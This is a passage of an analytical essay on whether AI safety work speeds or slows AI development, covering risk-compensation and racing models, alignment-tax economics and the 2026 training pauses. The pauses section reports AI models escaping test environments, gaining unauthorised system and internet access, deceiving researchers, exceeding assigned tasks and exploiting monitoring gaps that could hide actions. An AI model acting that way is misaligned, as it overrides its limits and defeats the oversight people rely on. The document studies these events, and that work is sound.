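This holds when *S* is greater than *k*. With less safety work than that, any capability is too dangerous to be worthwhile and the developer chooses *C* = 0. Putting *S* − *k* into the formula for survival gives:

probability of survival = e^(k/S − 1)

The probability of survival falls as *S* rises if *k* is positive. Suppose *k* is 1. When *S* is 2, the developer chooses a *C* of 1, and the probability of survival is 61 percent. If *S* doubled to 4 and *C* stayed at 1, survival would rise to 78 percent. But the developer raises *C* to 3, and survival falls to 47 percent.

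The developer goes this far because it weighs proportional gains against proportional losses. One more small step in capability increases its payoff by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) and reduces survival by a proportion of 1/*S*. The developer stops where the two are equal. Doubling *S* halves the loss, so the developer doubles *C* + *k* from 2 to 4. Since *k* is still 1, *C* rises from 1 to 3, which means capability triples when safety work doubles.

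If the developer thought life without AI was as bad as a catastrophe, *k* would be zero. *C* would then rise in exact proportion to *S*, and the chance of survival would stay at 37 percent however much safety work anyone did. In this version of the model, safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, which means the developer thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe.

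The developer's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 when *S* goes from 2 to 4, because the larger benefit outweighs the greater danger. Suppose a neighbour gets the same benefits from AI but values life without it at 10 instead of 1. The neighbour's expected payoff falls from 6.67 to 6.14, and would have been 10 if the developer had built nothing. A commenter on Trammell's essay doubted that developers and safety researchers differ much in what they want, and thought they disagree mainly about how large the danger is. Trammell thought both kinds of disagreement exist.

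The size of the effect depends on the formula for survival. In reply to another comment, Trammell tried 1 − *C*²/*S*, which makes the first steps in capability almost harmless. When *k* is 0, survival is again constant, this time at two-thirds. When *k* is 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 reduces survival from about 85 to 81 percent, a much smaller drop than the one from 61 to 47 percent under the earlier formula.

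### The limit on useful capability

Trammell's simplest model also assumes that the developer always gains from more capability. In reality, a company has limited money, chips and customers, so at any given time there is a level of capability it would not exceed even if there were no danger. Suppose that *C* cannot exceed 3 and *k* is still 1.

| Safety work (S) | C with no limit | Survival with no limit | C limited to 3 | Survival with the limit |
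|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With the limit, survival falls until *S* reaches 4 and then rises. At an *S* of 8, it is 69 percent. The developer would like to raise *C* to 7 but can't, so further safety work makes the system safer without making it more powerful. Still, survival doesn't return to 61 percent, its level at an *S* of 2, until *S* reaches 6.

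Trammell thinks flying followed a similar path. If aircraft had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would have flown, so there would have been few crashes. Early safety improvements made flying popular, which led to more deaths. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

The developer's response also depends on how safe it believes the system is. In Dai's argument, leaders see that researchers have solved the legible problems but do not know about the others, so they overestimate the system's safety. Suppose that work on legible problems raises *S* from 2 to 3, but the developer believes it has risen to 4. The developer then chooses a *C* of 3, and the true probability of survival is only 37 percent. With an accurate belief, it would have chosen a *C* of 2, and the probability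 would have been 51 percent. Warning the developer that the work achieved less than it seemed to would therefore save more lives than publicizing its success.

Safety research can also help for a time, because the developer may need years to build a more capable system, and everyone is safer until then. Trammell therefore prefers safety work that the developer will take a long time to offset, and work that protects people from moderately capable systems the developer was going to release anyway. Safety methods for a very powerful system that the developer had shelved as too dangerous are more likely to lead to its release. He also suggests combining safety work with a legal limit on capability, or testing systems to correct a developer's mistaken belief that they are safe.

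His model leaves out the possibility that a developer responds to others' safety work by doing less of its own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies, one that builds a general-purpose system and one that adapts it to a particular use. A weak safety standard that binds only the second company can backfire, because the first company takes that standard into account when deciding how safe to make the system. Suitable standards for both companies make the product safer and better than no regulation would, since each can then rely on the other to do its part.

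### How competition uses up a safety advance

Competition gives developers another reason to trade added safety for more power. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of firms racing to build a risky technology. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, begins its explanation with a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet the systems in use a few years later are as dangerous as before.

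In the model, each level of performance has a maximum level of safety, and a firm can build a more capable system if it accepts more risk. A safety breakthrough raises the maximum safety at every level of performance. This also lets a firm increase performance without taking more risk than before, and competition rewards it for doing so.

A simpler example with two firms shows how this can use up the entire breakthrough. Each firm's chance of winning the market is its own share of the two firms' combined performance. The chance that its system causes no disaster is:

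safety = 1 − performance ÷ S

In this example, a firm gains only if it wins the market and avoids a disaster. When *S* is 3, each firm does best with a performance of 1 if the other does the same. Each then has a 50 percent chance of winning, and their systems are 67 percent safe.

A breakthrough then raises *S* to 6. If neither firm changed its performance, their systems would be 83 percent safe, and each would have a 42 percent chance of winning safely. But a firm that raises its performance to 1.5 wins 60 percent of the time with a system that is 75 percent safe, so its chance of a safe win is 45 percent. Its rival responds, and both have reason to keep raising performance until they reach 2. Each then has a 50 percent chance of winning again, and the systems are again 67 percent safe.

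Neither firm has gained an advantage, and the public faces the same risk from more powerful systems. Both firms would have been better off if they could have agreed to stay at 1. The example somewhat exaggerates their behaviour because it treats losing the market as no better than a disaster. A firm that would rather lose than cause a disaster would take fewer risks to win.

The outcome changes once the firms can't raise their performance any further. If 2 is the highest achievable performance and another breakthrough raises *S* to 9, the firms would like to move to 3 but have to stay at 2. Their systems are now 78 percent safe. Trager and colleagues call this limit the performance boundary, beyond which extra performance costs too much to be practical.

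Firms that care little about safety are already at this boundary, so they have no room to respond to a breakthrough and the public gets the full benefit. Firms that care somewhat more are below it and may use up a small safety advance completely. For these firms, only an advance large enough to bring them to the boundary is sure to make the public safer. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious.

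Total risk can even rise in their model, but only if the safety method works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. The model also assumes that the boundary stays fixed. If a safety method helps researchers build more capable systems, as RLHF may have done, it moves the boundary outwards and gives even reckless firms some room to compensate.

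A method that works only on less capable systems can improve the outcome by giving firms a reason to stay with those systems. Sharing a method only with the leading firm can also help. If the leader has already reached the boundary, sharing it with the firm behind can reduce risk too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines whether cheaper computing power would make competing developers safer. That depends on whether extra computing power improves safety or performance more quickly. If one developer cares much more about safety than the rest, subsidising that developer can be better than subsidising any of its competitors.

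In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms choose how fast to approach a safety threshold, knowing that a disaster would hurt both. They may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Safety research that lowers the risk could therefore remove the fear that had kept them from racing. Holding back is also harder when the firms can hide how capable their systems are.

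Real people may respond less neatly to changes in risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but they could lose their gains. They often chose it even when the risk of that loss could reach 90 percent. Participants who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead, and once both players had chosen it, they were more likely to continue. People who take risks at every level of danger can't become much less careful when the danger falls. But the participants could lose only their winnings in a game, and a company's leaders may be more careful when many lives are at stake.

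### Are developers holding back?

Dai's argument and both economic models apply only if developers are holding back because of danger. Dai's leaders are waiting for a solution, Trammell's developer chooses less capability than it would without the risk, and the cautious firms in the competition model stay below the performance boundary. If a developer is already going as fast as it can, making its system safer reduces the risk without speeding it up, unless the work also makes the system more capable.

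A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that most AI developers were already moving at full speed, and that the world might continue this way until it achieved a great success or a disaster. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thought risk compensation would matter more once companies could build systems with enormous benefits but also large risks, because they would then have a reason to hold back. The training pauses and withheld releases of 2026 suggest that some companies have begun to hold back.

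In these models, safety research is more valuable when AI companies are reckless, even if the research helps those companies. A critic who thinks company leaders ignore obvious dangers can't consistently argue that solving those dangers speeds up deployment by making the leaders willing to proceed. The critic could still object that the research makes AI more capable or attracts more customers.

The commenter also thought that safety research could help cautious companies by giving them a shared understanding of the danger. If ten companies estimate a system's risk separately, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release it, even if the other nine are right to wait. Research that brings their estimates closer to the truth makes this mistake less likely, and may do so even if it also produces a new safety method.

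A company that delays a release may be holding back for safety, but it may also be short of chips, afraid of lawsuits or still fixing ordinary faults. The evidence for safety is better if the company has a finished model that customers want and gives up significant revenue by keeping it off the market. It is more convincing still if the company named, before it saw the test results, the danger that would make it wait. If it then releases the model while that danger remains, its leaders were not waiting for a solution.

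Evidence of risk compensation would have to show that a company used a safety advance to do something it had previously considered too dangerous. Trammell suggests RLHF as a possible case, since more reliable models may have made companies willing to release more capable ones. Confirming this would require finding a more capable model that a company had held back as unsafe and then released because RLHF was ready. Release plans from before and after a safety advance could show this, but companies rarely publish them.

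## How safety work slows development

Safety work can also slow a developer down. It uses people and computing power that could have gone into capability research, it can make the finished system more expensive or less useful, and it sometimes uncovers a problem serious enough to make the developer stop. The time lost depends partly on whether the developer can catch up afterwards.

### What safety research takes from capability research

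*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this takes 18 months at full speed.

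The company's compute doubles every six months. Its progress depends on how much of that compute goes into capability research:

speed of progress = research productivity × √(compute used for capability research)

Research productivity rises tenfold over the 18 months because the company uses its own models to build better ones.

If the company doubles safety research from 5 to 10 percent of its compute and takes the difference from capability research, capability research loses 10 percent of its compute and becomes about 5 percent slower. By the model's equations, the final system then arrives about 18 days late. Safety researchers learn about 21 percent faster, which is a modest gain from twice the compute. An ordinary increase in safety research therefore slows development only slightly. To make the final system a year late, the company would have to cut capability research from 50 percent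 of its compute to 7.7 percent.

Skilled staff are limited too. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that from early April 2026 Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. This work took priority over research where necessary. Moving the product engineers probably slowed the adoption of AI more than it slowed progress in capability.

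### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

A regulator could ask a company for much more than a few extra percent, but would have to decide how much is enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares two promises, a risk ceiling that limits the danger in any month and a development deadline that limits how late the company may reach any level of capability. The deadline is there because a rival could overtake a company that waits too long. The paper sets it at 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader halted.

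The danger in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The paper measures it as a hazard, the rate per month at which the loss would happen if it had not happened yet:

hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from building a stronger one) × e^(−S)

*S* is the company's stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time *S* rises by 0.69. Using the usual 5 percent of compute for safety research for a month reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75 percent.

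A ceiling on the hazard makes the company wait until it knows enough to stay under that ceiling, however long that takes. A deadline alone limits the delay but not the danger. In the paper's example, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 per month, which means a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasts a month. This ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as the paper assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

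Keeping both promises requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge. With none, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82, even if nobody was building a stronger one. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If it puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, 30 months is too short and no plan can keep both promises.

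A workable plan also needs compute for building the model. In the paper's main plan, the company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so one-eighth of it can do the capability research that originally took half. The company can divide the rest between safety research and serving customers. The table compares several versions of the plan, assuming that safety research is as productive as expected.

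| Plan | Delay | Compute after the learning phase (capability / safety / customers) | Customer services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 50% / 5% / 45% | None | 75% |
| A year of learning, then all spare compute for safety | 12 months | 12.5% / 87.5% / 0% | 13% | 2% |
| A year of learning, then the usual share for safety | 12 months | 12.5% / 5% / 82.5% | 4.7% | 9% |
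| Cheapest version that keeps both promises | 7.5 months | 21% / 40% / 39% | 4.1% | 8% |

The second plan gives customers nothing for 30 months, but it has the widest margin for error. It meets both promises even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as expected, in which case the risk is 8 percent. The third plan exceeds the ceiling, although its total risk is only slightly higher than that of the cheapest plan.

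These results depend on untested judgements. The 75 percent risk comes from the AI Futures Project, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. The estimate of how productive safety research is comes from the same group's view that strict limits on risk could cut the 75 percent to about 40, which the paper treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. The main plan also depends on early safety knowledge continuing to protect later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, even the expected productivity would be too low for the plan. The paper's model also assumes that the company obeys the rules and that its compute keeps growing whatever the rules are.

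Slowing down without learning anything can raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose safety research achieves nothing and the company stretches the 18 months to 30 by cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of its compute. The risk rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything. The company waits while its model is least dangerous, then uses the compute it has gained to pass more quickly through the dangerous stages. This effect, called an overhang, helps only if catching up rapidly isn't especially dangerous in itself.

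The same overhang lets the company make up much of the lost time. Under the paper's equations, a 12-month pause at the start delays the company's finish by only about five months.

### The alignment tax

For InstructGPT, the alignment tax was a loss in test scores. Measured as a cost, it is:

alignment tax = cost of a safe system − cost of an unsafe system with the same performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager build this tax into their model of compute prices in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

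performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance rise with compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as its performance rises. If compute costs *r* per unit, the alignment tax is the cost of the compute needed for safety:

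alignment tax = r × (safety × performance^θ ÷ A)^(1/α)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer wants to double performance without lowering safety. The developer needs four times as much compute for performance. If θ is 1.5, it needs eight times as much for safety, so the tax takes up a growing share of its budget. If θ is 0.5, it needs only twice as much for safety, and that share shrinks.

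This explains the paper's main result, that more expensive compute makes identical developers safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a price rise leads developers to cut their compute for both performance and safety research to a quarter of what it was, which halves performance. If θ is 1.5, a developer's chance of causing no disaster rises from 80 to 85 percent, because the weaker system is much easier to keep safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls from 80 to 74 percent, because the loss of safety research matters more. Real developers would also change how they divide their compute between the two uses, but the paper finds that the same condition holds when they do.

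Jensen and his colleagues checked this result numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove it. They also don't know the real value of θ. It could be negative if only safe systems sell, as they suggest may happen with self-driving cars. Where safety pays for itself, as it partly did with RLHF, there is no safety tax to slow anyone down, and more expensive compute would make systems less safe. In his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising. He prefers discounts for developers that pass a safety audit.

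OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run them, though the amount varies a good deal. With a fixed amount of compute, the company could do about 17 percent less of the monitored work. If all its capability research needed this monitoring, and if research speed rises with the square root of compute, progress would slow by about 9 percent. The true slowdown is probably smaller, since some research needs less monitoring or none.

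### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work over safety concerns in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI model hosting company Hugging Face's systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. Some training soon resumed, but reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stayed paused for two weeks.

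OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The attack started the pause, and the safety assessment of Astra added to the restrictions.

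OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level and describes stronger protections against misuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* that the model took a while to come out because of the new safety standard. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before it assessed Astra, which makes the delay better evidence of restraint than if it had defined the level afterwards. But OpenAI released the model once it had added protections, rather than waiting for a less dangerous one, so safety work delayed the release and then made it possible.

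The September pause was wider and shorter. OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length as 11 days, so the pause began on about 20 September. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the time to have AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and repaired the flaws they found. An incident again started the pause, and safety testing added to the repairs the company had to make before ending it.

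Safety testing had a more direct role in stopping GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in the *New York Times*. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. Customers would dislike these faults too, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back.

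Anthropic's pauses also followed incidents. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing on 4 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that the company suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the company's 31 August post, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

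News reports disagree about when the outside evaluations would resume. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic's post gave no date, while ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says the company was lifting the pause.

Anthropic admitted in a later assessment that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. But the incidents happened during safety evaluations, with the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards deliberately switched off. Without those evaluations, Anthropic would have had no such incidents to react to, though similar behaviour might have appeared later in ordinary use.

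Outside pressure may have contributed, although neither company named it as a cause, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and a government body had published one of the Anthropic cases. Both companies have used the incidents to argue for a slower pace across the industry.

Outside researchers can find serious problems without stopping development. In October two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified the fixes. The report mentions no pause as a result of the review.

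### Did the companies make up the lost time?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade but received a later version. If OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, customers lost only a few weeks with an intermediate model. If repairing the faults in GPT-6.1 also delayed GPT-6.2, later models may be delayed too. OpenAI's release plans from before September would show which happened.

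The training pauses are harder to judge because they affected models that had no public release date. A company can also recover some of the lost time by using the overhang from a pause. If the 11-day pause had come at the start of the 18 months in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the final system would have been only about four days late. This estimate is rough at best, because OpenAI also had to change its security, and its monitoring still uses compute after the pause. Anthropic has a similar ongoing burden if its riskiest training environments need manual review.

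The 2026 pauses therefore seem to have delayed capability and deployment by days or weeks, though their permanent effects could add up to a longer delay. Only two companies paused, and a delay at one developer doesn't slow the whole field if its rivals use the time to pass it.

### Do careful developers fall behind?

There is an argument that technical safety research can make the leading developer more reckless. It has four premises:

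1. Developers with more capable AI improve their systems faster.
2. Careful developers progress more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, careful developers adopt new safety measures and reckless ones do not.

If all four are true, each new safety measure slows the careful developers but not the reckless ones. The reckless developers then pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to extend their lead. Those who accept the argument want to shift money and people from technical research to regulation.

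How long a careful developer keeps its lead depends heavily on how much a safety measure slows it down. Suppose the developer is two months ahead of a reckless rival, which keeps moving at the developer's original speed. If the measure makes the developer 9 percent slower, which is the most OpenAI's monitoring might do, it loses nearly three days a month and the rival overtakes it after about 22 months. If the measure makes it only 1 percent slower, the lead lasts more than 16 years.

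The first premise is plausible, especially if AI does more of the research on its own successors. But the effect was limited in 2026. Help Net Security reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Followers also have an advantage because they can copy methods the leader had to discover.

Events in 2026 partly support the second premise, since the new precautions slowed OpenAI down. But OpenAI lost that time after an incident that stronger precautions might have prevented. A developer that isolates its test systems properly from the start loses a little time every month and may avoid a sudden shutdown. Skipping such precautions saves time only if the developer is lucky or is willing to carry on after an incident.

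Recklessness is dangerous, but it can be hard to tell which developers are reckless. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, yet its checks still missed serious misalignment. Competition can also change how careful a developer is. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model, a developer with an overwhelming lead can spend more on safety, while one that is slightly behind may neglect safety to catch up. A careful developer that loses a small lead might therefore become less careful, which would make the outcome worse than the argument implies.

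The fourth premise depends on the alignment tax. Reckless developers have no reason to refuse a safety measure that improves their product. RLHF, for example, spread well beyond the group that developed it. Reckless developers are much more likely to refuse a measure that uses a fifth more compute and brings in no customers. Research that makes an existing safeguard cheaper therefore helps it spread more evenly among developers. Research that shows the need for an expensive new safeguard, without reducing its cost, is more likely to widen the gap between careful and reckless developers.

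Customers can close some of this gap by refusing to buy unsafe systems. This works best for faults that harm the buyer, such as those OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. A bank won't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it has done. But buyers have less reason to pay to protect other people, as with nuclear plants, and little reason to pay to prevent an accident inside a laboratory before the product exists.

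Regulation can address those dangers by requiring every developer to adopt the same safeguard. The safeguard may still slow all of them, but reckless developers no longer gain an advantage by skipping it. Such rules depend on technical research, so moving every safety researcher into policy would leave regulators with little to enforce. Regulators can't enforce a risk ceiling without a way to measure the risk, and they also need evidence that safety research is productive enough for developers to meet the ceiling in time.

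Inspectors would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so a developer could relabel some of its ordinary work as safety and appear to comply. National rules do not bind developers abroad, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* represents such a rival only by its 12-month deadline. If the rival is closer than that, even a rule that treats every domestic developer equally could let it take the lead.

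## What early understanding gives a small group

A developer two months ahead of its rivals can lose that lead by taking a little extra care. Some people understand what a technology will do years before most others, which gives them a different and longer lead, whether or not they can build it themselves. Such a group can buy things the technology will make more valuable, or build the technology first and own it. It can influence standards and research while few others are paying attention, and its members can become the experts whom officials and companies consult later. The value of each advantage depends on the group's lead time, the period before others catch up with what it knows or can build.

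### Trading on foresight

Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds, in 1794. He and his partners spent years trying to stop people from copying it, with little success. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that Whitney could have profited without a patent, because he was the first to know that cotton would become much easier to process. This was bound to affect the prices of cotton land, enslaved people and sites along the new transport routes, and he could have bought land before anyone else saw why it would be worth more.

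Hirshleifer calls this foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of something everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather. Its only advantage is that it comes early. He used a simple model to show that one person can profit from foreknowledge even when it doesn't benefit the community.

In the model, each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 more next year if the harvest is good, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit after a good harvest costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit after a bad harvest costs 0.5. One person then secretly learns that the harvest will be good. She sells her 80 bad-harvest claims, which she knows are worthless, for 40 units of present corn, and spends those on 133 more good-harvest claims. Next year she has 333 units instead of 200. No extra corn has grown, so other people have 133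 fewer units between them. If everyone had heard the news before trading, prices would have adjusted and each person would have had 200 units.

Early news has social value when people can use it to produce more. In a second version of the model, each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 more next year, but has to choose whether to prepare for a good harvest or a bad one. If everyone knows that the harvest will be good, they all prepare correctly and have 202.5 units each. If only one person knows, she has 337.5. She still prepares for a bad harvest, as everyone else does, because bad-harvest claims sell for more and she can sell hers before the others learn that the harvest will be good.

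Hirshleifer argued that a speculator's private gain need not be related to the social value. For example, a minor improvement in locomotive design might lead planners to move a railway line, which could drastically change land prices along both routes. He did not claim that the private gain is always larger than the social value, because a small benefit to each of many people can add up to more than one speculator's profit.

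The profit also depends on timing. Suppose cotton land costs $10 an acre, and a merchant who has heard about the gin correctly predicts that it will reach $20. She has $1,000, borrows $4,000 for up to two years at 10 percent a year, and buys 500 acres. If the price doubles within a year, she sells the land for $10,000, repays $4,400 and makes a profit of $4,600. The farmers who sold to her miss a gain of $5,000, which equals her profit plus the $400 in interest paid to the lender. If her purchases also lead some neighbours to clear their fields earlier, and this earns them $500, the social value of her foresight is about a ninth of her profit.

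Now suppose the price doubles only in the fourth year. When the loan comes due after two years, land has fallen to $9 an acre. The merchant has to sell everything for $4,500 but owes $4,840, so she has lost her $1,000 and is still $340 in debt. Two years later the price reaches $20, as she predicted. If she had used only her own money, she could have waited and doubled it, but doubling over four years is a return of about 19 percent a year.

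Whitney couldn't be sure whether cotton prices would rise or fall. His machine would push them down, but as Hirshleifer notes, many other events could have pushed them up, and nobody would have insured him against all of those. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy faces the same difficulty choosing between shares in chipmakers, software companies and power stations. Inventors may also have little money to invest. They could try to sell their information instead, but anyone can claim to know the future, and a buyer who hears enough to check the claim may no longer need to pay for it.

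Many people who think they have foresight are wrong. Hirshleifer compares them to racehorse owners. Suppose a race costs $100 to run, and finding out which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 from bets would not pay for the whole race, but several equally confident owners will share the cost, even though most of them will lose.

The merchant wants to keep the gin secret while she is buying land. Once she owns the land, she wants everyone to hear about the gin, because the land's price will rise only when other buyers believe in the gin. Hirshleifer considered this useful, since it gives speculators a reason to share what they know. But it also gives the merchant a reason to want the gin to spread quickly, especially if she has a loan to repay. An early group that invests in a technology it considers dangerous gains the same reason to want that technology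 to spread quickly.

### Owning the first version

A patent can turn a very short lead into years of control. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed claims to the telephone on the same day in 1876, before Bell had a working telephone. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) reports that Gray's design was better in some ways. The US Supreme Court nevertheless upheld Bell's patent, which covered any device that sent sound as an electrical current matching the shape of the sound wave. Bell's company went on to dominate the industry.

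Most first inventors do less well, because they are poor at turning an invention into a product. According to Lemley, other people had already invented the light bulb, and Thomas Edison succeeded with it partly because he had a better filament and partly because he manufactured it better. Henry Ford was one of many American carmakers, and his main contribution was a new way of making cars. Whitney had a patent but could not enforce it. An early group may see what to build before anyone else, but it still needs either the money and skill to manufacture the product or a right that courts will defend.

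### Setting a direction

A technology's direction is easiest to change before many people have built on it. Suppose two companies are developing a home battery, and an engineer proposes a plug that is safer for children. While there are only two prototypes, the change costs almost nothing. Once ten million homes have the old plug, replacing the plugs at $20 each would cost $200 million. But at the prototype stage no child has been hurt, so the engineer has little evidence that the change is necessary.

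David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described this problem in a 1980 book. The Collingridge dilemma, as it is now called, is that people cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change. He advised developing technologies in small steps, keeping designs flexible and learning from mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

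An early group that foresees the injuries while there are still only two prototypes may partly escape the dilemma. It then has to convince people who can't see the danger yet, which is the difficulty Dai describes with illegible problems. The group may also understand the technology much better than its effects. Whitney, for example, knew his machine as well as anyone but could not have predicted the price of cotton.

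The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asks which work on the largest dangers is worth doing early. In one of his examples, a researcher spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, but might then learn that a different danger mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved her problem anyway. Ord calls this inability to see distant problems clearly "nearsightedness".

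Suppose there are 20 possible problems that seem equally likely to matter, but only one will. In ten years, people will have narrowed the list to two. A year of work on one of the listed problems has a 5 percent chance of being useful if done now and a 50 percent chance if done in ten years. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Christiano's work on debate had a similar difficulty because the language models he needed did not exist yet.

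Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. One is what Ord calls course setting, which means finding a better direction before people have put years into the wrong one. Another is self-improvement, because someone who learns a skill or gains political influence early can use it for longer. The third is growth, because early recruits can go on to recruit others. He suggests that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, and that early effort on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same effort later. Money, influence and supporters also keep their value if the danger is not the one the group expected.

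Some research has to start early because each step depends on the last. Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early because he did not know how many years such research needs. He also thought a little early research on specific dangers was useful because it can show whether a danger is credible and give a new field academic standing.

He warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its original values or collapse. His figures are also judgements, and they depend on how far away the danger is. In 2014 he relied on a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. He therefore recommended putting more effort into growth and course setting for the next decade, and more into specific dangers after that. That decade has passed, so by his reasoning the balance should now have shifted towards work on specific dangers.

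### Becoming the people others consult

An official who has a week to decide about an unfamiliar technology cannot learn it in that time, so she asks people who have studied it for years. Their answers affect which dangers she takes seriously and which policies she considers. The physicist Leo Szilard had this kind of influence when he helped warn the US government about atomic bombs. So did the geneticists who in 1974 called for a pause in some experiments.

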